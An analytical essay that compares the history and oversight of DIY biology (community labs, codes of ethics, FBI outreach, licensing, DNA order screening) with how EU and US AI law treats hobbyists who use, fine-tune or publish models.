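DIY biology, meaning biological experiments done outside universities, companies and government laboratories, has had about twenty years to spread and has caused little known harm. Face-swap video, by contrast, spread within months because anyone with a suitable computer could copy the method. DIY biologists work at home or in community labs, shared laboratories that members usually pay to use. Early commentators expected them to transform an industry, and some feared they would make dangerous germs. Codes of conduct, police outreach, licensing and supplier checks developed over the same years, so the history of DIY biology is evidence about both forecasting and which controls reach amateurs.

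### What people expected

In 2005 Rob Carlson, formerly of the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, wrote in *Wired* that "the era of garage biology is upon us" and suggested that readers buy a laboratory on eBay. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* (2017) cites Carlson's estimate that a home genetic engineering laboratory might cost as little as $1,000. In October 2010 *Nature* asked whether hobbyists could "ferment a revolution", and its editors urged professional scientists to welcome them.

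Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023), in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, describe how the FBI put amateur biologists under surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that the owners had dangerous chemicals. In 2010 a US presidential commission on bioethics worried that amateurs had the freedom of researchers without an institution to hold them responsible. Kuiken, in *DIYbio*, quoted a headline from around 2012, "Amateurs Are New Fear in Creating Mutant Virus", as an example of overblown alarm.

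Optimists and alarmists both assumed that cheap equipment would soon give ordinary people the abilities of a professional laboratory. Carlson's own experience only weakly supported this, because he used the garage laboratory he set up in 2005 to continue a project from his time at the institute.

### What amateurs did

Laboratory equipment became affordable. Kevin Chen, who co-founded both a community lab in Montreal and a start-up, told a Canadian government meeting in 2016 that his laboratory had cost $3,000 to set up. Two enthusiasts started the website DIYbio.org in 2009 as a meeting place for hobbyists, and Genspace in New York opened the first community lab in 2010. *Do-it-yourself biology* (Kolodziejczyk and Malone, 2018) reports at least 168 groups worldwide by 2017, including 55 in Europe, 50 in the United States and 22 in Asia.

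The number of people who did experiments is harder to estimate. Brookings counted nearly 30,000 "enthusiasts, followers, biohackers and citizen scientists" around some 50 American spaces. That is about 600 per space, far more than could have worked at its benches, so most had probably only joined a mailing list or attended an event.

The growth did not continue everywhere. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada between 2020 and 2022. British activity had peaked around 2016–17, and by 2022 only two UK community labs, in London and Cambridge, had the registration required to work with genetically modified organisms. Organisers blamed rent, lack of money, exhausted volunteers and the pandemic. Some groups had become what members called "zombie spaces", which still had web pages but no longer answered messages. In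 2026 DIYbio.org's directory listed 64 community labs and a few dozen other groups. The directory may count groups differently from the 2017 survey, so the two totals do not show how far numbers have fallen.

Many of the amateurs were trained biologists. In a 2021 survey that Eireiner cites, 76% of respondents had a natural science degree or were studying for one. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what an untrained person can do.

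Most of what they produced was teaching, kits and equipment:

- **Teaching.** Community labs ran workshops, and firms such as Amino Labs in Canada sold simple kits to schools. A writer for the New Yorker, who had done no laboratory work since school, used a $209 kit to make a small genetic change to bacteria in one weekend.
- **Equipment.** Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues, in *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, trace the laboratory-robot company Opentrons to Genspace, and it now operates in several countries. Other amateurs designed cheap versions of a standard machine for copying DNA.
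- **Medicines.** The Open Insulin Project began in 2015 with the aim of making insulin for $7 a vial, against $175 to $300 for commercial products. It was still an aim when Mehlman and colleagues wrote in 2023.

The equipment makers, who combined motors, electronics and software, fared much better than people who tried to make a biological product. The same difference appears in diabetes care. People who automated their insulin delivery at home could buy the monitor, the pump and the insulin, and only had to link them with software. Making insulin takes laboratory skill, which nobody sells as a component.

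One Canadian organiser told Eireiner that there was "not too much to show for it", despite the movement's potential. Organisers in all three countries said that training newcomers took more time than volunteers could give. Beginners in professional laboratories learn from a mentor, but community labs could seldom offer more than workshops. Carlson was roughly right about when the equipment would become accessible, but access to it did not give people the skills to use it.

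### Known incidents

The incidents that critics of DIY biology cite most often are these:

| Year | What happened | Who was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Students in iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, tried and failed to build a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread quickly through a wild population | The environment, had it worked and escaped |
| 2017 | German authorities found drug-resistant, disease-causing bacteria in an American kit that was meant to contain a harmless strain | People who bought the kit |
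| 2017 | Josiah Zayner, who sells kits through a company called The Odin, injected himself on a live video with a treatment meant to enlarge his muscles, which did not work | Himself |
| 2018 | Aaron Traywick, head of a biotechnology start-up, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage at a conference | Himself |
| 2020 | Several groups made Covid-19 vaccines, injected themselves and published their work | Themselves and anyone who copied them |

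None of these incidents led to an outbreak, and the most serious risk to strangers came from a manufacturer's error. In 2023, Mehlman and colleagues knew of no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs and thought that self-experiments had not caused serious harm. The competition's organisers responded to the failed gene drive by adding safety rules on gene drives, including a ban on releasing them.

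The list is probably incomplete. A person who caught a mild infection from a home experiment would have little reason to report it, and a doctor might never learn the cause. A large outbreak or a death would be much harder to miss, so the record is better evidence about disasters than about small accidents.

### Codes, advice and laboratory rules

The DIY biology movement first attempted oversight by writing down its values. DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* contains two drafts from 2011, one by delegates from five European countries who met in London in May and the other by North American groups who met in San Francisco in July. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, the two groups had intended to write a single global code. The North American draft has seven principles, and the European draft has ten, including modesty and accountability. Both limit biotechnology to peaceful purposes,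 and their only instruction on safety is "Adopt safe practices". Neither has been formally revised since 2011.

Many groups list or link to the codes on their websites, which shows approval but not a change in behaviour. Zulkefli and colleagues find three weaknesses in this kind of self-regulation: the codes are too general to cover every activity, people judge their own projects too favourably, and compliance may be low when no one checks for violations or punishes them.

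Later documents were more practical. In 2020 a group of safety leaders from community labs published a 260-page handbook, though it gave no specific advice on newer gene-editing methods because official guidance did not yet exist. When the pandemic drew thousands of people to an online platform called Just One Giant Lab, its members set up a board of safety advisers within weeks. The board turned away at least one project, which is direct evidence that oversight by amateurs can stop a project. Members disagreed about whether the board should be able to forbid projects or only advise on them.

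In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, launched "Ask a Biosafety Expert," a service that let anyone, including people who did not belong to a lab, send questions to a panel of safety professionals. It was the one form of oversight designed for lone amateurs, though it could help only those who knew they had a question. The service ran for several years and closed because of the cost of liability insurance, which was needed because an adviser might be sued if an experiment went wrong. Mehlman and colleagues say that people working alone have had almost nowhere to ask since then.

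Community labs have more power over their members because they control access to the lab. Most allow only Biosafety Level 1 work, the lowest of four international levels, which covers organisms that pose little risk to people or the environment. At least one Californian lab also allows Level 2, for moderate hazards. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires members to clear projects with a safety group, declare every material they bring in and keep modified organisms in the lab. It also forbids injections. In December 2011, Genspace recruited an outside board of academic, government and industry experts to review some of its projects.

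These rules are probably the most effective part of the movement's self-government, because someone checks the work before it begins and can refuse it. The absence of reported lapses is consistent with this. But the labs chose the safest kind of work, so they would probably have had few serious accidents even with looser supervision.

Mehlman and colleagues propose extending this kind of review to people outside labs. Volunteers would comment on projects in confidence, and an amateur who followed their advice would get liability insurance and a stronger defence in court. Hobby rocketry offers a precedent, since its national association insures members. Someone would have to pay for the scheme, though, and insurance costs ended the earlier service.

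### The FBI and other agencies

The FBI gradually moved from raids to cooperation. In 2006, between the two raids, it set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction. The agent Edward You ran a programme there that sought contact with amateur and synthetic biologists. From 2009 the FBI sent observers to their meetings, conferences and labs. Jason Bobe, a co-founder of DIYbio.org, joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on its mailing list were spammers and the rest were law-enforcement officials. The FBI also organised yearly conferences with safety training and sponsored iGEM, and some labs told agents about their events and experiments.

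Outreach could reduce risk because members will notice a stranger with alarming plans long before the police do, and they are more likely to call an agent they have met. Mehlman and colleagues conclude that the FBI monitors the field successfully. Testing that conclusion would require a count of tips or investigations. The lack of a known attack is weak evidence for it because such attacks are rare everywhere.

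The FBI's outreach also depended on trust, which was easier to build in the United States than in Europe. European amateurs were more suspicious of the bureau's motives, and it had no authority to oversee them. Their own governments varied in how much contact they made. British regulators had no regular contact with amateurs and relied on outsiders such as academics for information. In Germany, several amateurs wanted to speak to an official but did not know which one, and one asked Eireiner for a name.

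Canada's public health agency came closest to the American model without involving the police. It held national meetings for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. Many attendees praised the meetings, but they also praised the agency for adding no new rules, so their approval is evidence of a good relationship but not of greater safety. The relationship could be useful in an emergency, because officials would know whom to call.

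### Licences

A 1990 German law allows people to do genetic engineering only in licensed facilities, whether or not they sell anything. In January 2017 the federal consumer protection office reminded owners of home kits that breaking the law could bring a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison. Kolodziejczyk and Malone report that this surprised the DIY community. Many of the people the law covered had evidently not known that it applied to them.

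The law seems to have shaped what German groups do. Much of their work involves mushrooms, farming or environmental monitoring, with no genetic modification. *Envisioning grassroots science* describes modest and often temporary spaces in basements, community centres and shared offices, which usually operate at the lowest safety level. Most of the Germans Eireiner interviewed were content with the limits on genetic modification but complained about the cost of equipping a laboratory to the legal standard. The interviews may underrepresent people who were breaking the law, since they would have had good reason not to volunteer.

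British law also confines genetic modification to registered centres, and one organiser called the barriers "very, very, very high". But Germany's movement was still growing while Britain's shrank, so licensing does not explain how many people take part, and it probably has more effect on what they do. Australia also requires licences for work with certain modified organisms.

Licensing requirements apply to people working alone, but inspectors can't enforce them without knowing who those people are. Kolodziejczyk and Malone doubted that strict rules like Germany's would be effective. Mehlman and colleagues add that a ban could drive people to work in secret, out of sight of both officials and more experienced amateurs.

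Governments regulate some other hobbies directly. American amateur radio operators must pass an exam, which licensed volunteers run under federal supervision. Owners of recreational drones above a certain weight must register them, and home brewers may make no more than 200 gallons a year per household. But a small biology experiment in a spare room is harder to detect than a radio signal or a drone.

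### Rules for people who sell kits

In the United States, most rules that might cover DIY biology depend on commercial activity or public funding. The Environmental Protection Agency can regulate modified microbes only in commercial activity, and the National Institutes of Health oversee research that they fund or that takes place at institutions they fund. A self-funded hobbyist who sells nothing falls outside both.

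The FDA came closest to closing this gap. In 2017 it warned sellers that gene therapies for people to give themselves, and kits for making them, were illegal to sell without its approval. The agency has no power over experiments that use nothing from interstate commerce, or over instructions not tied to a product. It would probably need a warrant to inspect a home, and it lacks the staff to visit thousands of them. By 2023 it had taken no enforcement action against any individual amateur.

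The evidence that the warning changed amateurs' behaviour is weak. Traywick injected himself in public after it, in February 2018, and the home-made vaccines followed in 2020. The warning may have discouraged firms from selling treatments openly and led some amateurs to reconsider, but people who injected themselves to make a political point were unlikely to obey it.

In response to Zayner's injection, California passed a law in 2019 that requires sellers of "gene therapy kits" to label them as not for self-administration. The law restricts only sales, though The Conversation described it as a ban on using gene-editing kits outside professional laboratories. According to MIT Technology Review, no product on the market met the law's definition of a kit.

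Official checks on products worked better than warnings about conduct. The German authorities found the contamination by examining a commercial kit, about two months after their announcement on home genetic engineering. Amateurs who relied on the manufacturer's assurance of safety would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Amateurs have to go to a supplier for this DNA, so screening does not depend on finding them first.

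Screening was voluntary at first. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and some other suppliers agreed to ship only to valid business addresses, not to homes or post office boxes. Experimenters told researchers that suppliers did not check whether an address belonged to a business. The rule therefore hindered careful amateurs, while less scrupulous ones could get around it.

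The United States nearly made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for federally funded science in 2025, but an executive order that May paused the plan, and the replacement missed its deadline. The government issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by about 11 October 2027.

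Experts quoted in the same report welcomed the change but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the rules for letting suppliers skip screening of sequences below a minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover new machines but not those already in laboratories, and that there are other ways of altering organisms. Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure whether the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would get enough money to do the work.

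The policy's most important limit for amateurs is that it covers only people with federal funding, and hobbyists usually pay for their own work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use existing text to extend the rules to everyone. Esvelt hopes that companies will apply the same checks to all their customers anyway. That is plausible, because running one screening system may be simpler than running two, but a supplier that does not want federal customers does not have to screen at all.

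*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts on screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. By 2030, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or desktop synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting the first goal could still leave almost one supplier in five without full screening, and a person who wants to avoid checks needs only one. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants suppliers' practices kept secret enough that nobody can easily tell which of them might let an order through.

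Screening orders can protect the public only if the supplier recognises a dangerous one, and it does not address self-injection with ordinary materials. It is still the form of oversight most likely to reach someone who does not belong to a group, and the closest parallel to the checks that AI providers can make on their customers.

### The argument that community norms work

Sundaram (2021) argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much oversight already exists inside the labs. Sundaram also asks whether unregulated work must be unsafe and whether official oversight leads to safer practice, two questions that critics tend to skip.

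The history of the labs supports Sundaram's case. They adopted review committees, training and limits on hazardous work before any law required most of them to. Members also watch one another. A Canadian interviewee told Eireiner that people could hardly succeed in DIY biology without joining a community and becoming known to it. If so, the most capable people are also the ones others are most likely to observe.

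One objection to relying on norms is that they do not bind people who stay away from the group. Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* accepts that norms will do little about individuals intent on harm, but adds that such a person could just as easily work in a government, university or commercial laboratory. That is a fair defence of DIY biologists against the charge that they are unusually dangerous, but it does not show that norms would stop a dangerous one.

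Nobody knows how many biohackers work alone. The Conversation reports research in which 92% of biohackers worked in community labs, but surveys reach club members much more easily than people who tell no one about their work. Eireiner says home workers were probably under-represented among the interviewees. Canadians talked openly about their home laboratories, while some British and German participants avoided the subject. In 2026 American authorities discovered an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas. Whatever its purpose, the case shows that people can equip a home laboratory without joining any movement.

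The forms of oversight differ most in how well they reach such people:

| Oversight | Whom it covered | Whether it reached someone working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of 2011 | Groups that chose to adopt them | Only if the person looked for them |
| Ask a Biosafety Expert | Anyone with a question | Yes, if they asked, until it closed |
| Community lab rules | Members of the lab | No |
| FBI outreach | People at meetings and labs | Rarely |
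| German licensing | Everyone in the country | In law, but inspectors would have to find them |
| FDA warning and California label | Sellers | Only through what they bought |
| DNA order screening | Customers of suppliers that screen | Yes, when they ordered |

### Whether oversight or difficulty prevented harm

Kuiken argued that the alarm was overblown because critics overestimated what amateurs could do and underestimated their ethics. Defenders of DIY biology often give both reasons together, but any protection that came from amateurs' ethics might last as the work gets easier, while any that came from the difficulty of the work will weaken as tools improve.

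There is good evidence that amateurs find laboratory biology difficult. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) reports that amateur members of community labs struggled with even basic experiments, and that those doing more sophisticated work tended to be trained biologists. Several years later, organisers described training problems to Eireiner, which suggests that this had not changed much. Mehlman and colleagues, who favour self-government, also accept that dangerous work needs more skill than most people in home laboratories have.

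A third explanation is that the people with enough skill had already learned caution elsewhere. Ikemoto, in *DIY Bio*, argues that established science fostered the movement, which has so far quietly followed scientific values and norms. On this view, the 2011 codes mostly recorded what members had learned at university. That protection would weaken if many people without laboratory training joined, even if they all signed the code.

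It is also possible that hardly anyone wanted to do harm, and that too few people took part for a rare event to occur. Suppose that 2,000 people did experiments for 15 years, or 30,000 person-years, without a disaster. The usual statistical rule for events that have never happened puts the highest plausible rate at about three divided by the number of person-years:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 disaster per 10,000 person-years

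The record would therefore rule out only rates above about one disaster per 10,000 participants a year. If 200,000 people took up the hobby, a rate just below that would produce about 20 disasters a year. The number of participants is an assumption, and the true rate is probably far lower, but the safety record of a small community is not enough to establish that a large one would be safe.

Some kinds of evidence would help to separate oversight from difficulty:

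| Evidence | If oversight prevented harm | If difficulty prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committees' records | Many risky proposals refused or changed | Few risky proposals, and many projects abandoned for lack of skill |
| People working alone | More harm than among lab members | About as little harm |
| Countries with stricter rules | Less harm than in permissive ones | No clear difference |
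| Steps that become easier | Little change while oversight continues | More harm |

The evidence so far is mixed. No country in Eireiner's study, from permissive Canada to strict Germany, is known to have had a disaster. This suggests that the severity of the law was not decisive, although with so few events anywhere, the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The board at Just One Giant Lab refused a project, and the best-known self-injections, which community lab rules like BioCurious's would have forbidden, took place outside such labs. Both facts suggest that oversight has some effect on the people it reaches.

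Self-injection is risky but takes little skill, so people could do it despite disapproval from other DIY biologists and a warning from the FDA. More recently, a much larger group has begun to inject unapproved peptides, short chains of amino acids, which they buy online and use on advice from internet forums. The sellers do all the difficult work, so the buyers need neither a laboratory nor contact with the DIY biology movement, and its norms have had little influence on them.

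Difficulty explains better than norms why amateurs have not made dangerous germs, though norms probably explain much of the good conduct inside community labs. AI is the main reason to doubt that this work will stay difficult, but trials with novices have not yet measured how much current models help in the laboratory. Safety committees could publish how many proposals they refuse and why, without naming anyone. DNA suppliers could do the same for orders, separating private customers from institutions. If refusals of private orders rose as AI models improved, regulators would have evidence, before any amateur succeeded, that more of them were attempting risky work.

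## What AI law asks of amateurs

AI law leaves much the same gap as the rules on DIY biology. The main AI statutes in Europe and the United States place almost no duties on hobbyists who use or alter a model at home, because the duties fall on people who supply AI commercially or train models with far more computing power than a hobbyist could afford. The rules most likely to apply to someone at home are criminal offences, which cover anyone who commits the act.

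### Personal use in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes "providers", who develop an AI system or model and supply it, from "deployers", who use one. Article 2(10), as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The Act's definition of a deployer, as reproduced by Springlex, also excludes them. A family that runs an assistant like Stevens therefore has no duties as a deployer under the Act.

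The Act does not define "purely personal". Data protection law has a similar exemption, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about other parishioners on a home page. The court held that publishing the details to anyone on the internet was not a household activity. If courts read the AI Act the same way, use would stop counting as purely personal at publication, even if nobody pays.

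The law is less clear for builders than for users, because Article 2(10) lifts only deployers' duties. A person can become a provider without charging anyone, either by placing a system on the market or by "putting it into service", which includes supplying it for one's own use. Read literally, this could make someone who builds a high-risk system for the home a provider. But few home projects are in a high-risk category, and the duties for those categories have not started yet.

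Supplying something counts as placing it on the market only if it is part of a "commercial activity", which can be unpaid. The Commission refers readers to its *Blue Guide* on product rules for the meaning of such terms. Under the guide, occasional supply by hobbyists does not normally count as commercial. Regular supply might, so an amateur who maintains a popular free tool for years has less protection than one who posts a file once.

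### The open-source exemptions

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions for open-source work. The broadest, Article 2(12), excludes AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5 or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people or generate text, images, sound or video, as most AI hobbyist projects do.

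Two of the others concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers who release such a model openly need not write technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on it, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

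Amateurs can lose these exemptions without meaning to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that allows use, modification and redistribution, and a ban on commercial use disqualifies it. A hobbyist who adds such a ban to stop companies profiting from the work therefore has more duties than one who lets anybody sell it. Charging for access also ends the exemption, as does showing advertisements on the only site that hosts the model, but offering optional paid support does not. According to recital 103, in a copy from the data protection firm DATUREX, posting on an open repository does not in itself count as charging, and neither do sales between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover).

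### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who alters another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission proposed an answer in its guidelines of July 2025. Modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the indicative sign of such a change is that

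computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

The computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the test becomes a comparison of amounts of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 5 trillion. An amateur who fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, uses 30 million tokens, or two millionths of the original amount.

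Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 for any other. A top gaming card performs about 10^14 operations a second at best, so it would need more than ten years to reach even the lower threshold. A thousand such cards could reach it in about four days at full speed, so a volunteer group could in principle exceed it. The Commission would then usually treat the group's coordinator as the provider.

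Modifiers who meet the test have to document only their own changes and data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, they take on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little computing power but plainly affects the risk, so computing power is a poor measure of some changes. The Commission could still treat someone who makes such a change as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that every case needs its own assessment. It also assures developers that most fine-tuning will not bring a provider's duties, so amateurs have good reason to assume that theirs will not.

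### One amateur, step by step

Suppose an accountant in Porto downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on family recipes for her own use. She then publishes the weights, sets up a free chat page, and finally charges €5 a month for the page.

| Step | Duties for the model | Duties for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes and uses it at home | None | None |
| Uploads the new weights for free | None, because she is far below one-third | None, because weights alone are not a system |
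| Opens a free chat page | None | Probably none while it is an occasional hobby |
| Charges €5 a month | None | Must tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and mark its output as AI-generated |
| Sells a version that ranks job applicants | None | The high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 |

Charging for the chat page makes it commercial, but it does not make her the model's provider, because provider status depends on computing power. She could even charge for the weights and still have no obligations under the model rules. A free page could also count as commercial if it carried advertising or promoted her accountancy practice.

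A hobbyist who charges takes on light duties. She can meet the first with one line at the top of the page. The second requires a mark that software can detect, which is harder for an amateur and probably depends on tools that other people supply. Fines for small businesses are capped at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. With ten subscribers and no other business, she would take in €600 a year, so a regulator could fine her at most €18. An order to take the page down would affect her more than the fine.

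Ranking job applicants is different because the Act classes it as high-risk. Before the first sale, she would need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, even though the underlying model is the same.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, did not change any of the provisions used in that example, including the personal-use exclusion, the definitions of provider and deployer, Article 2(12), and the duties of those who provide general-purpose models. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Sellers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output,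 but someone who launches a paid chat page now does not get that extension.

The change most relevant to amateur builders is a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A supplier breaks it if the system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes and the supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

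An open-source licence does not exempt a system from this ban, but under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system. This matters because the maker of a downloadable model cannot repair copies that other people hold. A hobbyist's free release could still fall outside the ban if it involved no commercial activity and did not count as putting a system into service.

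The ban also covers users, but only those who are deployers, which the Act defines to exclude private individuals. It therefore probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate at home. The recitals leave such conduct to criminal law. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing such fakes a crime by June 2027 where it is likely to cause serious harm.

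### American thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same thresholds in its amended form and takes effect in January 2027.

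A gaming card working at full speed would take about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hobbyist can't reach that threshold by starting from a huge open model either, because SB 53 defines a developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The two laws may still affect amateurs by changing what large developers release.

### The debate on restricting open weights

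On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models, which it hosted, for customers everywhere. The ban has since ended. The federal government could not have used its powers this way over downloaded models. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right points, since developers lose control once they publish the weights.

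A wider argument followed about whether to restrict open weights at all. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies urged the government not to impose broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). The White House then completed its rules for testing advanced models before release. They ask for voluntary testing only of closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, and exempt American companies' open models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

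Most of the later proposals would promote open models. A bill that advanced in Congress would encourage the use of American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily, but concludes that the United States should build safer open models rather than leave the field to China.

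Most of the capable open models on Hedlin's list are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing would not stop hobbyists from downloading Kimi and GLM. To stop them, Congress would have to restrict downloading or possession, which would be the first federal AI rule aimed at what people run on their own computers.

### Laws that punish conduct

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The law has no threshold for revenue or computing power. For adult victims, it punishes publication and some threats to publish, so a person who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private does not break the law.

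Since May 2026 the same law has required sites that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty applies to sites of any size, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce it against non-profit organisations too. A hobbyist who runs a small public forum may therefore have to meet this deadline, but the law sets none for the developer of a model that other people use to make the images.

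Of the laws described here, the law in England and Wales reaches furthest into private use. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been an offence there since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it.

British ministers have also moved to ban certain AI tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the government announced that it would ban nudification tools. These rules target people like the anonymous developer who sold a nudification program in 2019.

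Police usually learn of a sexual deepfake when it reaches the victim, so the offence of private creation will mostly add a charge in cases that come to light for another reason. The offence may also deter people who had assumed that making the image was legal. Regular surveys of whether adults in England have made or shared sexual deepfakes, like the 2024 survey in ten countries, could show whether the new offence has had any effect.

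### Official action on OpenClaw

Governments that responded to OpenClaw mostly issued advice. In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies exposed their owners to attack and data leaks, and told organisations to check their access controls. The same month, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use such agents on computers holding sensitive data. In March, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office machines.

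None of these measures banned private use. In China, local officials were encouraging it at the same time, and a district of Shenzhen drafted subsidies for people who built businesses on the software. The restrictions applied to state employees, whose machines the state could inspect. Home users got the same warning, but no one enforced it, even though it was meant for the many who never change the default settings.

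### Whether amateurs should be exempt

The simplest argument for exempting amateurs from AI law is the cost of compliance. A day of paperwork is enough to stop someone from building a tool worth $250 to them, and they have no customers to share the expense. Many of the lost projects would have been harmless, and some, like the home-built insulin systems, might have been valuable. The AI Act's recitals justify its open-source exemptions by citing what free models contribute to research and economic growth.

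Privacy is another reason not to impose duties on home use. To enforce them, a regulator would have to learn what people run on their own computers. Enforcing Germany's law on home genetic engineering already raises a similar problem.

The free-expression argument concerns publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech under the US constitution, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. EU lawmakers accepted that their ban on AI systems that generate intimate images interferes with free expression, but defended it as narrow because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

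The case against exempting amateurs is that their tools can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Face-swap programs harmed women whether or not the maker charged for them, and the person who lost a gym place to someone else's agent had no seller to complain to. Whether makers charge is a reasonable guide to whether they can afford to comply, but a poor guide to who might get hurt.

Thresholds based on computing power also become less useful over time. Toner points out that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, so models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will eventually do what the first models above that line could do. Neither California's law nor New York's will cover the people who train them. Legislators can lower the threshold, but each reduction brings in more small developers, and eventually the amateurs the law was written to leave out.

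Careless amateurs are the hardest case for the law. Criminal offences generally require intent, and most of the AI Act's duties apply only to commercial activity, so someone whose free AI agent leaks a neighbour's messages may not have broken either set of rules. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but the victim has to identify the builder and pay for a lawsuit. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

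An exemption for amateurs is easiest to defend when a failure would hurt only the builder, and the law already treats people who modify their own houses this way. When a failure could hurt strangers, being unpaid is a weak reason to have no duties. A modest rule could, for example, require anyone who publishes an agent that acts on other people's accounts or data to turn on its safer settings by default. Regulators could check this by inspecting the published version, without entering anyone's home.

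## Controls held by model developers, hosting sites and payment firms

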